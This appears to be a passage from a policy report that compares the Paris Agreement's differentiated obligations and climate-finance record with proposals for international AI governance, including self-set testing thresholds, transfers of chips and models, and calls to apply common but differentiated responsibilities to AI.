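The parties adopted the phrase in Lima a month later, and more than 180 countries had submitted pledges by the end of the Paris conference. Delegations in Kyoto were still submitting their targets on the last night, whereas most of the pledges were in when the Paris talks began, and governments argued about the rules around them.

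### What the articles require

Much of the differentiation in the Paris Agreement depends on whether "shall", "should" or "will" applies to a given country. "Shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" makes a recommendation. "Will" lies somewhere in between, and lawyers disagree about how binding it is.

Article 2.2 provides that implementation of the whole agreement "will" reflect equity and CBDR, with the added words on national circumstances. It applies to every party but gives none a specific task. Governments use it to interpret the other articles, for example to argue that another country is doing too little for its means.

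The central duty, in Article 4.2, is the same for rich and poor countries. Each party "shall" prepare, submit and maintain a nationally determined contribution, and another paragraph of the article requires a new one every five years. Parties also "shall" pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" what they have pledged. The International Court of Justice calls the first duty an obligation of result, so a country that submits no pledge has breached it. It calls the second an obligation of conduct, which a country breaches if it does not make enough of an effort. A country that pledges a cut of 30 per cent and manages 20 has therefore not necessarily broken the agreement.

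Under Article 4.3, every country's new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond its last and reflect its "highest possible ambition", along with CBDR and national circumstances. This is meant to stop countries from going backwards, but each country judges its own highest possible ambition, and no body can send a weak pledge back.

Article 4.4 treats developed and developing countries differently. Developed countries "should" continue taking the lead with economy-wide absolute targets, which limit the total tonnes they emit. Developing countries "should" keep strengthening their efforts, and the article encourages them to move towards economy-wide targets over time.

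The final draft used "shall" for developed countries' emission targets, which American lawyers noticed on the last afternoon, 12 December 2015. Obama planned to join the agreement on his own authority because he could not expect a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and a legally binding emission target would have made joining that way very hard to defend. John Kerry, his secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not accept the text. After a long delay, an official of the UN climate secretariat read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, then brought down the gavel, and Nicaragua's complaint came too late. The change turned the strictest obligation on developed countries' emissions into a recommendation and allowed the United States to join.

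Article 13 sets the reporting rules, which are mostly the same for every country. Each party "shall" regularly report its emissions and the information needed to track progress on its pledge, and technical experts review the reports. The article also gives flexibility to developing countries that need it because of limited capacity. Under detailed rules that the parties agreed in 2018, each developing country decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility. For example, it may report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It has to explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will fix the problem, but the reviewers may not question its decision to use the flexibility. Article 13 also requires the process to be "non-punitive", so the main consequence of a poor record is publicity.

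The agreement's strictest rules therefore cover submitting pledges and reporting on them, while each country decides how much to cut its emissions.

### Which countries count as developed

Articles 4.4, 9 (on finance) and 13 use the words "developed" and "developing", but the agreement never defines them. Some governments think the 1992 annexes still determine which countries belong in each group, while others think a country's status changes as it grows richer. In 2023 the UN General Assembly, at Vanuatu's initiative, asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change, and both sides presented their views to the court.

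Argentina argued for fixed categories. In the passage that Badanova quotes, it equated developed countries with Annex I and developing countries with all the rest, and rejected any new category that lacked consensus. Under this approach, Singapore would remain a developing country until it agreed to move. South Africa called the categories dynamic but said a country moves up when it identifies itself as developed, so a rich state could delay the move indefinitely. Japan said differentiation was flexible and could change over time, and denied that CBDR could make developed countries solely responsible.

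The United States opposed fixed lists for its own reasons. The United States (2024) attached to its written comments remarks made in 2002 by Susan Biniaz, a State Department lawyer who later played a leading part in the Paris talks. Giving her personal opinion, she said that CBDR was neither necessary nor helpful, because negotiators could differentiate without it and nobody agreed on what it meant. She had negotiated the convention's version for the United States and called it "purposely ambiguous". Developed countries had not agreed whether they were to act first because they had caused the problem or because they had the means, so the drafters left room for both readings.

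Biniaz also gave examples of how governments use the principle. Developing countries had recently cited it as a reason not to help fund the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In talks on the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, Israel had tried to join the developed group because its waste facilities were comparable, but developing countries refused because they wanted to keep a clear line between the groups. She considered the climate convention's lack of any automatic movement between categories "probably a fatal flaw". Biniaz, an American negotiator, chose these examples to make a case, but the Israeli one shows that governments may refuse to let a country change category even when it volunteers for heavier duties.

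In its unanimous opinion of July 2025, the court inferred from the added words about national circumstances that a country's status can change. The judges held that these words leave the core of CBDR unchanged, but that status depends on an assessment of the country's current circumstances. This was close to Japan's argument and a defeat for Argentina. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, concludes that countries now fall along a spectrum and that a particular state's obligations can grow. She considers China the obvious case, though the judges did not name it.

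Badanova points out that the court did not explain who makes the assessment. A country's status could change by a vote of the parties, by its own declaration or automatically. She asks whether a country that became poorer could leave the developed group and draw on the Green Climate Fund, which currently serves only countries outside Annex I. The opinion undermines the argument that the old lists are permanent, but a government that refuses to change groups can still dispute any assessment of its circumstances.

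The court also held that states have a duty under customary law, apart from any treaty, to prevent significant harm to the climate. They must meet it with due diligence, which requires them to use all the means at their disposal but not to succeed. The judges called this standard "stringent" for the climate because the risk is scientifically beyond dispute. How much a state must do depends on its capabilities, and increases as its economy and capacity grow. A rich country therefore has to do more than a poor one to fulfil the same duty.

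The judges held that countries have only limited discretion over what they pledge, and that the pledges together must be capable of achieving the agreement's goals. The court treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal. This reading is stricter than the one many governments had preferred, but it is hard to apply to a single country, because if the pledges add up to too little, each government can say that the others should make up the difference. Advisory opinions also do not bind states, although courts and governments give them considerable weight.

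### Participation and the emissions gap

By 2025 only Iran, Libya and Yemen had never joined the agreement. National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026) reports that the UN climate secretariat had received 127 new pledges by the end of August 2026. They cover 154 parties, because the EU and its 27 members share one. Many arrived after the February 2025 deadline. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that under a third of the parties had submitted a new pledge by the end of September 2025.

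The pledges are weak. According to Geo.tv's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), the secretariat expects them to cut emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 per cent, and keeping it below 2°C would take 37 per cent.

UNEP's Emissions Gap Report of October 2026 measures cuts from 2025 instead, so its percentages are not directly comparable. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent by 2035 to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible, and that the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full and make similar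 efforts afterwards. If they also met their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C.

If every country kept its current pledge, warming would be only 0.2°C lower than under existing policies. Pledges that are too modest are therefore a bigger part of the problem than broken ones, as one would expect when each country sets its own.

Defenders of the agreement can point out that UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming when governments adopted it, so the outlook has improved a great deal. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Paris. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) notes that solar capacity has grown seven times faster than expected since the agreement was adopted. Falling panel prices would explain some of that growth without any treaty, although national climate policies helped create the market that made panels cheap.

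The latest projection is worse than the previous one, which put warming at 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met their pledges. UNEP attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions, according to The Times of Israel's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The withdrawal also makes the remaining countries look closer to keeping their pledges. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver seems to have narrowed, but Mail & Guardian explains that this is largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

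### The United States leaves twice

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Obama could join without Senate approval partly because Article 4.4 used the non-binding "should" instead of "shall", and his successor could leave without Senate approval too. The agreement requires a year's notice and imposes no penalty for leaving.

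In January 2026 President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. A country leaves the convention a year after it gives the UN formal notice, so the United States is still a party at the end of 2026. In October Scripps News described the administration as still "working to remove" the country from the UN's climate work, on the grounds that the international system puts unfair burdens on Americans. Senators had made much the same complaint about Kyoto, which exempted China. Under Paris, China has a pledge too, and each country, including the United States, sets its own, but the complaint about fairness has continued, at least in Washington.

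Leaving does not release a country from every duty. The United States urged the court to base its answer mainly on the climate treaties. The judges agreed that the treaties are the principal instruments but held that customary duties exist alongside them. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, a state that follows the treaties can generally assume that it meets those customary duties. A state outside the treaties has to show that its own policies meet those duties. Other governments and litigants can use this argument against the United States, but the opinion itself does not compel it to do anything.

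### Self-set levels for AI

A Paris-style agreement on AI might require every state to publish a pledge about which models its developers must test before release, renew the pledge every few years, and report on how it is carrying it out. States would find this easy to join. A trailing state that suspected the leader of trying to contain it would keep control over its own limits, and a state with no AI industry would have to change almost nothing. But each state would also choose its own level of safety.

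Suppose a trailing state pledges to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a measure the EU's AI Act already uses to identify the most capable models. The leading state's largest model took 100 units of computing to train, and the trailing state's largest took 5. The trailing state sets its threshold at 100, which sounds responsible because it matches the leading state's largest model.

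Suppose also that each year its developers triple the computing they use, and better methods, some copied from the leader, cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. After one year, a model trained with 15 units would be as capable as one trained with 45 units at the start.

| Years after the pledge | Computing used for the largest model | Computing the same result would have needed at the start | Test required |
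|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 15 | 45 | No |
| 2 | 45 | 405 | No |
| 3 | 135 | 3,645 | Yes |

These growth rates are invented, and slower ones would lengthen the timetable. In this example, the state keeps its pledge throughout, yet it overtakes the leader's original model during the second year and does not have to test anything until the third. If its developers neared the threshold, the government could also tell them to stay just below 100 units, and better methods would still make their models more capable.

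Under climate rules, other countries can partly make up for a weak pledge, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. UNEP can add up all the pledges and compare the total with the temperature goal. Testing thresholds for AI cannot be added up this way. If 20 states test their models carefully and another releases a dangerous one untested, the 20 states' tests do not make that model safer. States also have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the 1.5°C goal, so a court would have little to measure a pledge against.

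A rule of progression like the one in Article 4.3 would require the state to make a stronger pledge next time. But with five years between pledges, the new threshold would come three years after the state's developers had overtaken the leader's original model. The state could also claim that lowering its threshold from 100 to 90 counts as progress.

Requiring the state to publish the size of its largest model every year would help more. Other governments could see in the first year that a threshold of 100 covered none of its models, and could press for a lower one while it still mattered. The rule would have to be stricter than Article 13, which lets a developing country decide for itself that it lacks the capacity to report in full.

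## Money and technology in return for commitments

Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses how much to cut its emissions, but developed countries must help developing countries pay for climate action. That duty goes back to the 1992 climate convention, in which poorer states accepted obligations and richer states promised money and technology in return. Governments could make a similar bargain over AI, but a poorer state might ask for the same chips and models that developers need to build the most dangerous systems.

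### The bargain in the treaties

Article 4.3 of the convention (United Nations, 1992) requires Annex II countries to provide "new and additional financial resources". They must cover the agreed full cost of the reports that developing countries owe under the treaty, and the "agreed full incremental costs" of other measures, such as programmes to limit emissions. An incremental cost is the extra cost of choosing the climate-friendly option over the ordinary one. If a coal plant costs 100 million dollars and a wind farm with the same output costs 130 million, the incremental cost is 30 million. The recipient must also agree on the measure with the convention's funding body, so a government cannot build the wind farm first and claim the money afterwards.

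The article sets no total and no deadline. It calls for "appropriate burden sharing" among the paying countries but contains no formula for it.

Article 4.5 requires Annex II countries to take "all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance the transfer of environmentally sound technologies and know-how. They must also support developing countries' "endogenous capacities and technologies", meaning their ability to develop and make these technologies themselves. The first duty is loose because companies own much of the technology, and a government can argue that handing over company patents is not practicable.

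Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries keep their promises on money and technology. This could be a prediction, because poor countries cannot carry out measures they cannot afford, or a condition, so that a country that receives no support is allowed to do less. Developing countries lean towards the second reading. According to Reuters' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*, they argue that they cannot agree to more ambitious climate deals if the economic powers do not deliver the money.

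The Paris Agreement kept developed countries' duty to pay. In *Finance after COP29* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Anandita Uppal, a law student, contrasts two paragraphs of Article 9: developed countries "shall provide" financial resources, while other parties "are encouraged" to do so voluntarily. The article on finance therefore kept the "shall" that American lawyers removed from the article on emission targets. But Article 9 does not name a sum. Governments settle the sums in separate decisions, and it would be hard to show that any one country had breached its duty by paying too little.

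Many developing countries have made part of their climate pledges conditional on support. According to the UN climate secretariat's figures, these conditional targets account for a third of the 9 per cent cut in emissions that current pledges could deliver by 2035.

### The first 100 billion dollars

In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020, and the parties later extended the goal to 2025. "Mobilise" covers public grants and loans as well as private investment that public money helped attract. Developed countries reached the goal in 2022, two years late, with 115.9 billion dollars. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), they provided and mobilised 132.8 billion in 2023 and 136.7 billion in 2024. The OECD counts the money at the donor countries' request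 and will not have figures for 2025 before 2027.

Most of these sums are commitments, which can take years to turn into payments. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) tried to trace the payments by using statistical methods and AI tools to match each promised project to the money paid out for it. They checked the matches against development banks' own records. For 2024 they found 60.4 billion dollars in payments, compared with 101.6 billion in reported public finance.

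| Public climate finance in 2024, billion dollars | Reported | Payments traced |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from governments and EU institutions | 43.9 | 32.1 |
| Through development banks and international funds | 57.7 | 28.4 |
| Total | 101.6 | 60.4 |

The small mismatch in the last column is due to rounding. The banks and funds account for about 70 per cent of the gap. Development banks lend for large projects such as power lines and railways and pay out as construction proceeds, so some of the missing money will probably arrive later. The matching may also have missed some payments. But a government that accepted a duty because of the money reported for 2024 would have received much less than that during the year.

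The poorest countries also receive little of the money. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that low-income countries received 7 per cent of the total and that loans made up most of the public finance. Only $34.7 billion went to adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change, such as by building sea walls. Unlike a solar farm, a sea wall usually earns no money to repay a loan. Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, told the magazine that the two-year delay and the reliance on loans had damaged trust.

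### From Baku to Antalya

In Baku in November 2024, the parties agreed on a new goal of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise the total to 1.3 trillion a year by then. According to Uppal, the G-77 and China had demanded 1.3 trillion a year from developed countries by 2030. She reports that defenders of the 300 billion goal thought it better than a deadlock while donors' budgets were under pressure. Climate finance grew by 3 per cent in 2024 and would have to grow by more than 7 per cent a year from that level to reach 300 billion by 2035.

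Since then the prospects have worsened. Donors usually pledge climate finance for several years at a time, and most of those pledges ran out in 2025. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that only five countries had made new ones, and Britain was the only major donor among them. The new pledges come to about 11.7 billion dollars a year, down from around 40 billion. Germany, France and Japan had not yet announced theirs, so the fall overstates the eventual loss, but no one expects anything from the United States. Rivera and colleagues calculate that 64 per cent of direct government finance in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to.

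The next two annual conferences of the parties (COPs) did little to fill the gap. At COP30, held in the Brazilian city of Belém in November 2025, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035 but did not set a base year. Tripling the 2024 figure would give about 104 billion dollars, and tripling the 2019 figure around 60 billion. Governments also set up a two-year work programme on climate finance. Bolivia had proposed it on behalf of a group of developing countries that wanted to examine the duty in Article 9.1, according to Asianet Newsable's *COP31 Finance Talks Stall as Developing Nations Seek Clear Rules*. The EU, Britain and other donors did not want the programme to become a formal item of negotiation.

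The decision reached at COP31, which ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, sets out workshops and reports, with reviews in November 2027 and November 2028, but no new amount of money, according to Libnanews' *COP31*. The later review date is a small win for the developing countries, which had wanted the work to continue until then. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reported that the Centre for Science and Environment called the outcome largely procedural. Countries pledged about 50 million dollars to the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least 1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

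Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments left a proposed adaptation target of 120 billion dollars undecided. The conference also failed to adopt its main political text, the Antalya pact. The EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact, which contained no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on stronger commitments on fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an organisation critical of developed countries, and much of their account relies on unnamed sources. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite thinking it weak on finance. If so, money was not the immediate cause of the breakdown, but the EU was asking for these commitments when it had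 little new money to offer in return.

### Whether China and the Gulf states should pay

The duty to pay still falls on developed countries, in practice roughly those on the Annex II list in 1992. China has the world's second-largest economy, but as Reuters notes, the UN does not count it as developed, so the OECD leaves its climate finance out of the total. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have no duty to pay either.

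European governments want more countries to contribute to climate finance. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that any discussion of new finance was doomed if the EU was expected to provide it. Bloomberg took the remark as aimed at China and the Gulf states, according to News.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*. Austria's environment minister, Norbert Totschnig, said that industrialised countries could not pay alone in the medium term. A draft of the finance decision in Antalya included language on adding contributors.

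Ability to pay supports the Europeans' position, since the Gulf monarchies are rich and China can plainly afford to help Mali or Bangladesh. The argument from past emissions is less clear-cut, because developed countries produced most of the emissions up to 2019 and many people in China are still much poorer than most Europeans. Developing countries also suspect that donors want others to pay so that they can pay less themselves. They have some reason to think so, since several European governments are cutting their aid budgets while asking for new contributors.

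China can already give money voluntarily under Article 9.2 without changing its status as a developing country. A duty to pay would move it into the developed group for one purpose, and other governments could then argue that it belonged there for emission targets too. A compromise could count voluntary contributions towards a common goal without changing the legal categories. This would bring in some money from new donors, but they could stop giving at any time. Uppal prefers duties that grow with a country's wealth and emissions, starting with a smaller share than that of the older industrial states.

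### Paying exempt countries for cuts

The Clean Development Mechanism, which grew out of Brazil's proposal at Kyoto, was another way to move money. A company in a country without an emission limit could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. It could sell the credit to a government or company in a country with a limit. Each credit let the buyer emit one more tonne, so the exchange left world emissions unchanged only if the seller's cut was real and would not have happened without the payment.

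Some of the largest early projects involved factories in China and India that made a refrigerant called HCFC-22. The process also produces a waste gas, HFC-23. Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that produced 30 kilograms of the waste gas with each tonne of refrigerant could receive 351 credits for burning it. At 10 euros each, the credits would bring in about 3,500 euros, more than the tonne of refrigerant sold for.

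Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling refrigerant. Buyers would pay more than 4.5 billion euros for work that cost about 100 million. A grant for the burners would have achieved the same cuts for a small fraction of that price. By contrast, the ozone treaty's fund pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of a change.

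The high price also gave factories a reason to produce more waste gas. The mechanism's rules were meant to prevent this by limiting credits to a plant's past output and to a maximum rate of waste. Lambert Schneider, a German researcher on carbon markets, examined the plants' monitoring data in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011). He found that some plants had generated more HFC-23 when they could claim credits for it than when they could not. Host governments also had a reason not to require factories to burn the gas, since a factory could not easily earn credits for obeying the law. The EU stopped accepting these credits in its own carbon market in 2013.

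Cames and colleagues assessed the mechanism for the European Commission in *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016). For 85 per cent of the projects, which could supply 73 per cent of the credits available from 2013 to 2020, they judged it unlikely that the cuts were both additional, meaning they would not have happened without the credits, and not overestimated. They judged this highly likely for only 2 per cent of projects and 7 per cent of the credits. Wind and hydropower projects often earned so little from credits, compared with the cost of building them, that investors would probably have gone ahead anyway. These judgements are about types of project, and some individual wind farms may well have needed the money. But if even half of the doubtful credits represented no real cuts, buyers used them to cover a large amount of emissions that no cuts elsewhere had offset.

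Both problems could arise with AI. If a fund paid developers for each dangerous model they agreed not to release, developers would have a reason to train more such models. If it paid a state to stay below a limit, and that state had few chips and no frontier developer, it might be paying for restraint the state would have shown anyway. A fund would do better to pay for something it can count that is useful in itself, such as a working test laboratory.

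### The proposed Global Fund for AI

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a global fund of 3 billion dollars to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, Anews reported. He described the sum as less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Berker (2026). In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still listed the fund among his proposals. The fund therefore has a target but no pledged amount, which is about where climate finance stood before Copenhagen.

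The target is small, at about 2 per cent of the climate finance reported for 2024. It could pay for a lot of training and a modest amount of computing, but it would hardly change who owns the computing power. In July, Guterres put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. If the fund copied the climate lists, China would have no duty to contribute and could be eligible for support, although it has the second-largest share of this computing power.

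The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposes an AI centre and network modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. Developing countries ask the climate centre for technical support, and it also assists their national counterparts. In Antalya, governments chose UNEP to host it for at least five years and welcomed a budget estimate of 106.2 million dollars for that period, or about 21 million dollars a year for the whole developing world. An AI centre with similar funding could advise on procurement, train officials and put governments in touch with experts, but it could not supply much computing power.

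UNCTAD suggests a shared facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly fund machines that few of them could afford alone. It also wants to make open-source AI easier to access by connecting repositories and giving them common standards. UNCTAD presents all of these proposals as ways to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. A treaty that also limited frontier AI would have to treat each of these proposals differently, because advice, computing power and models carry different risks.

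### Aid for using, testing and building AI

If a recipient installs a solar panel badly, or would have bought one anyway, the donor has wasted money, but the panel cannot make climate change much worse. Even with the HFC-23 factories, the harm came from how the rules rewarded them, not from the burners they installed. Chips and model weights (the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves) are riskier to transfer. A recipient can use the same chips to run a translation service or to train a new model. With a copy of a model's weights, it can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on to others, and the donor cannot recall the copy.

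The danger of transferring chips depends on how many are transferred. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips for three months. A country that received 1,000 of those chips for its hospitals and universities would need 25 years to do the same computing. Such a gift would be fairly safe on its own, although better training methods could shorten the time and a state might combine chips from several sources. A gift of 50,000 chips would cut the time to six months. A treaty could therefore limit how much computing power countries receive as support, instead of banning such support.

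Aid for using AI would cover internet connections, skills training, local data, and enough computing power to run existing models. Much of it could be access to models and chips in data centres elsewhere. Their operators can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off a large training run. This aid is compatible with limits on frontier AI, as long as the limits already allow the models being provided.

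Aid for testing would pay for evaluators, secure laboratories and access to the models under test. It supports restraint directly, because a state that can test models can carry out its own duty and check foreign developers' claims. The call for control that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 asks for this kind of capacity in every region. Sharing this capacity carries some risk, because evaluators look for ways to draw out a model's full capabilities, and some of their tests involve hazardous knowledge about biology or cyberattacks. A laboratory could share its general methods widely and keep the most sensitive material under tighter control.

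Aid for building frontier AI would consist of large numbers of chips, the weights of the newest models, or the methods used to train them. If the leading state slowed down and gave these to a trailing state as compensation, the trailing state could reach or pass the leader's level, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement. A joint facility like CERN might be an exception, if its members shared control and it was subject to the same limits as everyone else. But scientists who learned to build frontier models there could take that knowledge home, so the limits would have to apply in their own countries too.

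Most states could therefore accept help with using and testing AI in exchange for duties such as reporting incidents and inspecting data centres. These duties are worth having even from a country with no frontier developer, because a company that wanted to avoid limits elsewhere might move there. China is a harder case because it has its own models and evaluators, so a fund for skills and basic computing would offer it very little. It would be much more interested in more advanced chips, which American export rules withhold. The United States could relax those rules only if it had a reliable way to check that the chips were not being used for training runs above the agreed limit.

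### Support and dependence

Support for using and testing AI would meet most of the needs that governments and the UN have named. Guterres talks about health care, education, food systems and jobs, and he told the audience in Shanghai that a third of humanity was still offline. A clinic in Malawi that wants help reading X-rays needs electricity, a connection and a model that works in local conditions, none of which requires Malawi to train the world's most capable model. UNCTAD's main headings are infrastructure, data and skills.

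The objection is that this would leave countries as permanent customers. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in late 2024, according to UNCTAD. A supplier could raise its prices, or its government could order it to cut off a country during a dispute. UNCTAD also warns that large companies have less reason to build fair relationships with small countries than with large markets. The duty in Article 4.5 to support developing countries' own technologies came partly from this kind of worry. That duty suits a climate treaty, since everyone gains if another country learns to make cheap solar panels, whereas a country that learns to build frontier AI becomes one more state that has to observe the limits.

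Some forms of support would reduce the dependence without helping a recipient reach the frontier. A fund could buy modest computing centres that recipient countries own and run. It could also pay to adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, if the models are well behind the frontier and have passed safety tests. Contracts could guarantee access to foreign data centres for ten years and require a neutral body to approve any cut-off. Recipients still could not build the most advanced systems, and some governments will object to that for reasons of security or status, whatever they receive in return. But most recipients cannot build such systems now, so they would be giving up a distant option for help they could use soon.

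The record of climate finance is a good reason to ask for the help first. Developed countries met their first climate finance goal two years late, and in 2026 many had announced no finance for the following years. If an AI treaty copied Article 4.7, a donor that cut its aid budget could give a recipient grounds to stop testing, and a developer there might release a dangerous model untested. Donors could instead pay several years of testing costs into the fund before the duty began. If the payments later stopped, the recipient could lose its subsidised computing and perhaps withhold some of its own contributions, but its developers would still have to test their models.

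## Who has asked for differentiated AI obligations

Few organisations have asked for CBDR to apply to AI. The clearest requests come from an expert report published by a conference organisation based in China and a joint statement by civil-society groups, rather than from governments. The G77 and China defended the exemption for developing countries at Kyoto, but they did not mention CBDR in their main statements on AI in 2026. Developing countries mostly ask for help with AI and a larger say in the rules.

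### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. In November 2025 its AI safety programme published a plan for a global system of AI rules centred on the UN, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The report is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

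Its contributors complain that "the principle of differentiated responsibility is not reflected in the governance structure". They say developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on decisions. They propose a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", which would assign obligations according to a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", roughly the laws and institutions it already has. Technologically leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. An appendix gives two precedents, CBDR in the climate convention and the lighter trade rules that the World Trade Organization allows developing countries.

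The report doesn't list countries, set a threshold or give a procedure for sorting countries into groups. Its three criteria can also conflict. China could claim lighter obligations because UN climate bodies still treat it as a developing country, yet its technological capacity is second only to that of the United States. Kuwait is rich but has no frontier AI developer.

It is also unclear whether the obligations would depend on a company's technology or on its home country's level of development. In the first case, Alibaba would owe the same risk assessments as an American company with a similar model, while in the second, Alibaba might owe less.

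Other parts of the report suggest that the contributors do not want to exempt anyone completely. They want all countries to observe safety baselines and red lines, and they would require companies and research institutions to carry out standardised risk assessments. They also warn of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in one country becomes a risk for the whole world, much as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. They probably mean that everyone would have the same minimum duties and leading developers would have extra ones. But the complaint about compliance burdens implies some relief for poorer countries, and the report does not specify how much.

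### The civil-society statement

In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement ahead of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Forum has 45 member organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance has 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the second of their five demands was to apply common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to international cooperation on AI.

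Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that coalitions of these groups want common but differentiated responsibilities to apply between developed and developing countries. They argue that an unequal world economy holds back digital infrastructure and skills in poorer countries. To correct this, they want global commitments to support "locally-led AI infrastructures and models in the South".

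Two months earlier, one of the coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum, had asked governments to recognise CBDR as a "ground norm" for AI. Its submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), bases this request on international solidarity and the need to redress the lasting effects of "extractivism". The coalition uses this word for an economy in which companies take data, knowledge and natural resources from poorer countries while the profits go elsewhere. This is an argument from past harm, whereas the World Internet Conference report bases obligations on what a country can do now. The harm is mainly economic and social, and has little to do with the risk that a frontier model escapes control.

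The coalitions want richer countries to owe poorer ones money and infrastructure, but they do not ask for weaker safety rules in developing countries. They call for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. In its own submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum also asks for binding standards instead of voluntary commitments, and for mandatory risk assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system.

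China's place is unclear, as it is in the World Internet Conference report. The coalitions complain that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI and control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Under the climate lists, China could receive support, but the coalitions' complaint implies that it should pay. The summaries of the statement include no sum, deadline or formula for sharing the cost.

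### Lighter duties, more help and a larger say

Governments and campaigners often ask for lighter duties, more help and a larger say in making the rules all at once, but these would affect safety differently. Under a treaty on testing before release, lighter duties would let some developers test less than others, while help would pay for tests that everyone still had to run. A country with a larger say would vote on which capabilities count as dangerous, and its developers would then follow the same rule as everyone else's. If most countries voted for an easy test, the rule could still be weak, but it would be equally weak for the leading state.

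The World Internet Conference report's appendix cites CBDR as a precedent for two requests, unequal obligations and, in another row, consultations in which every country takes part. The report supports the second request well, citing UN figures that show only seven of 193 member states had taken part in all seven of the major AI governance initiatives proposed in recent years, while 118 had taken part in none. But the two requests are separate, since a country can join every negotiation without getting lighter duties, and Kyoto's exempt countries would have kept their exemption even if they had stayed away from later meetings.

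People who want more equality in AI sometimes differ on what to ask for first. In Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Berker 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan of Fudan University argue that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". They think it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories, but harder to enable them to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and obtain computing power. Their point applies to safety too, since a government with a vote but no evaluators would have to rely on other countries' test results when deciding how to vote.

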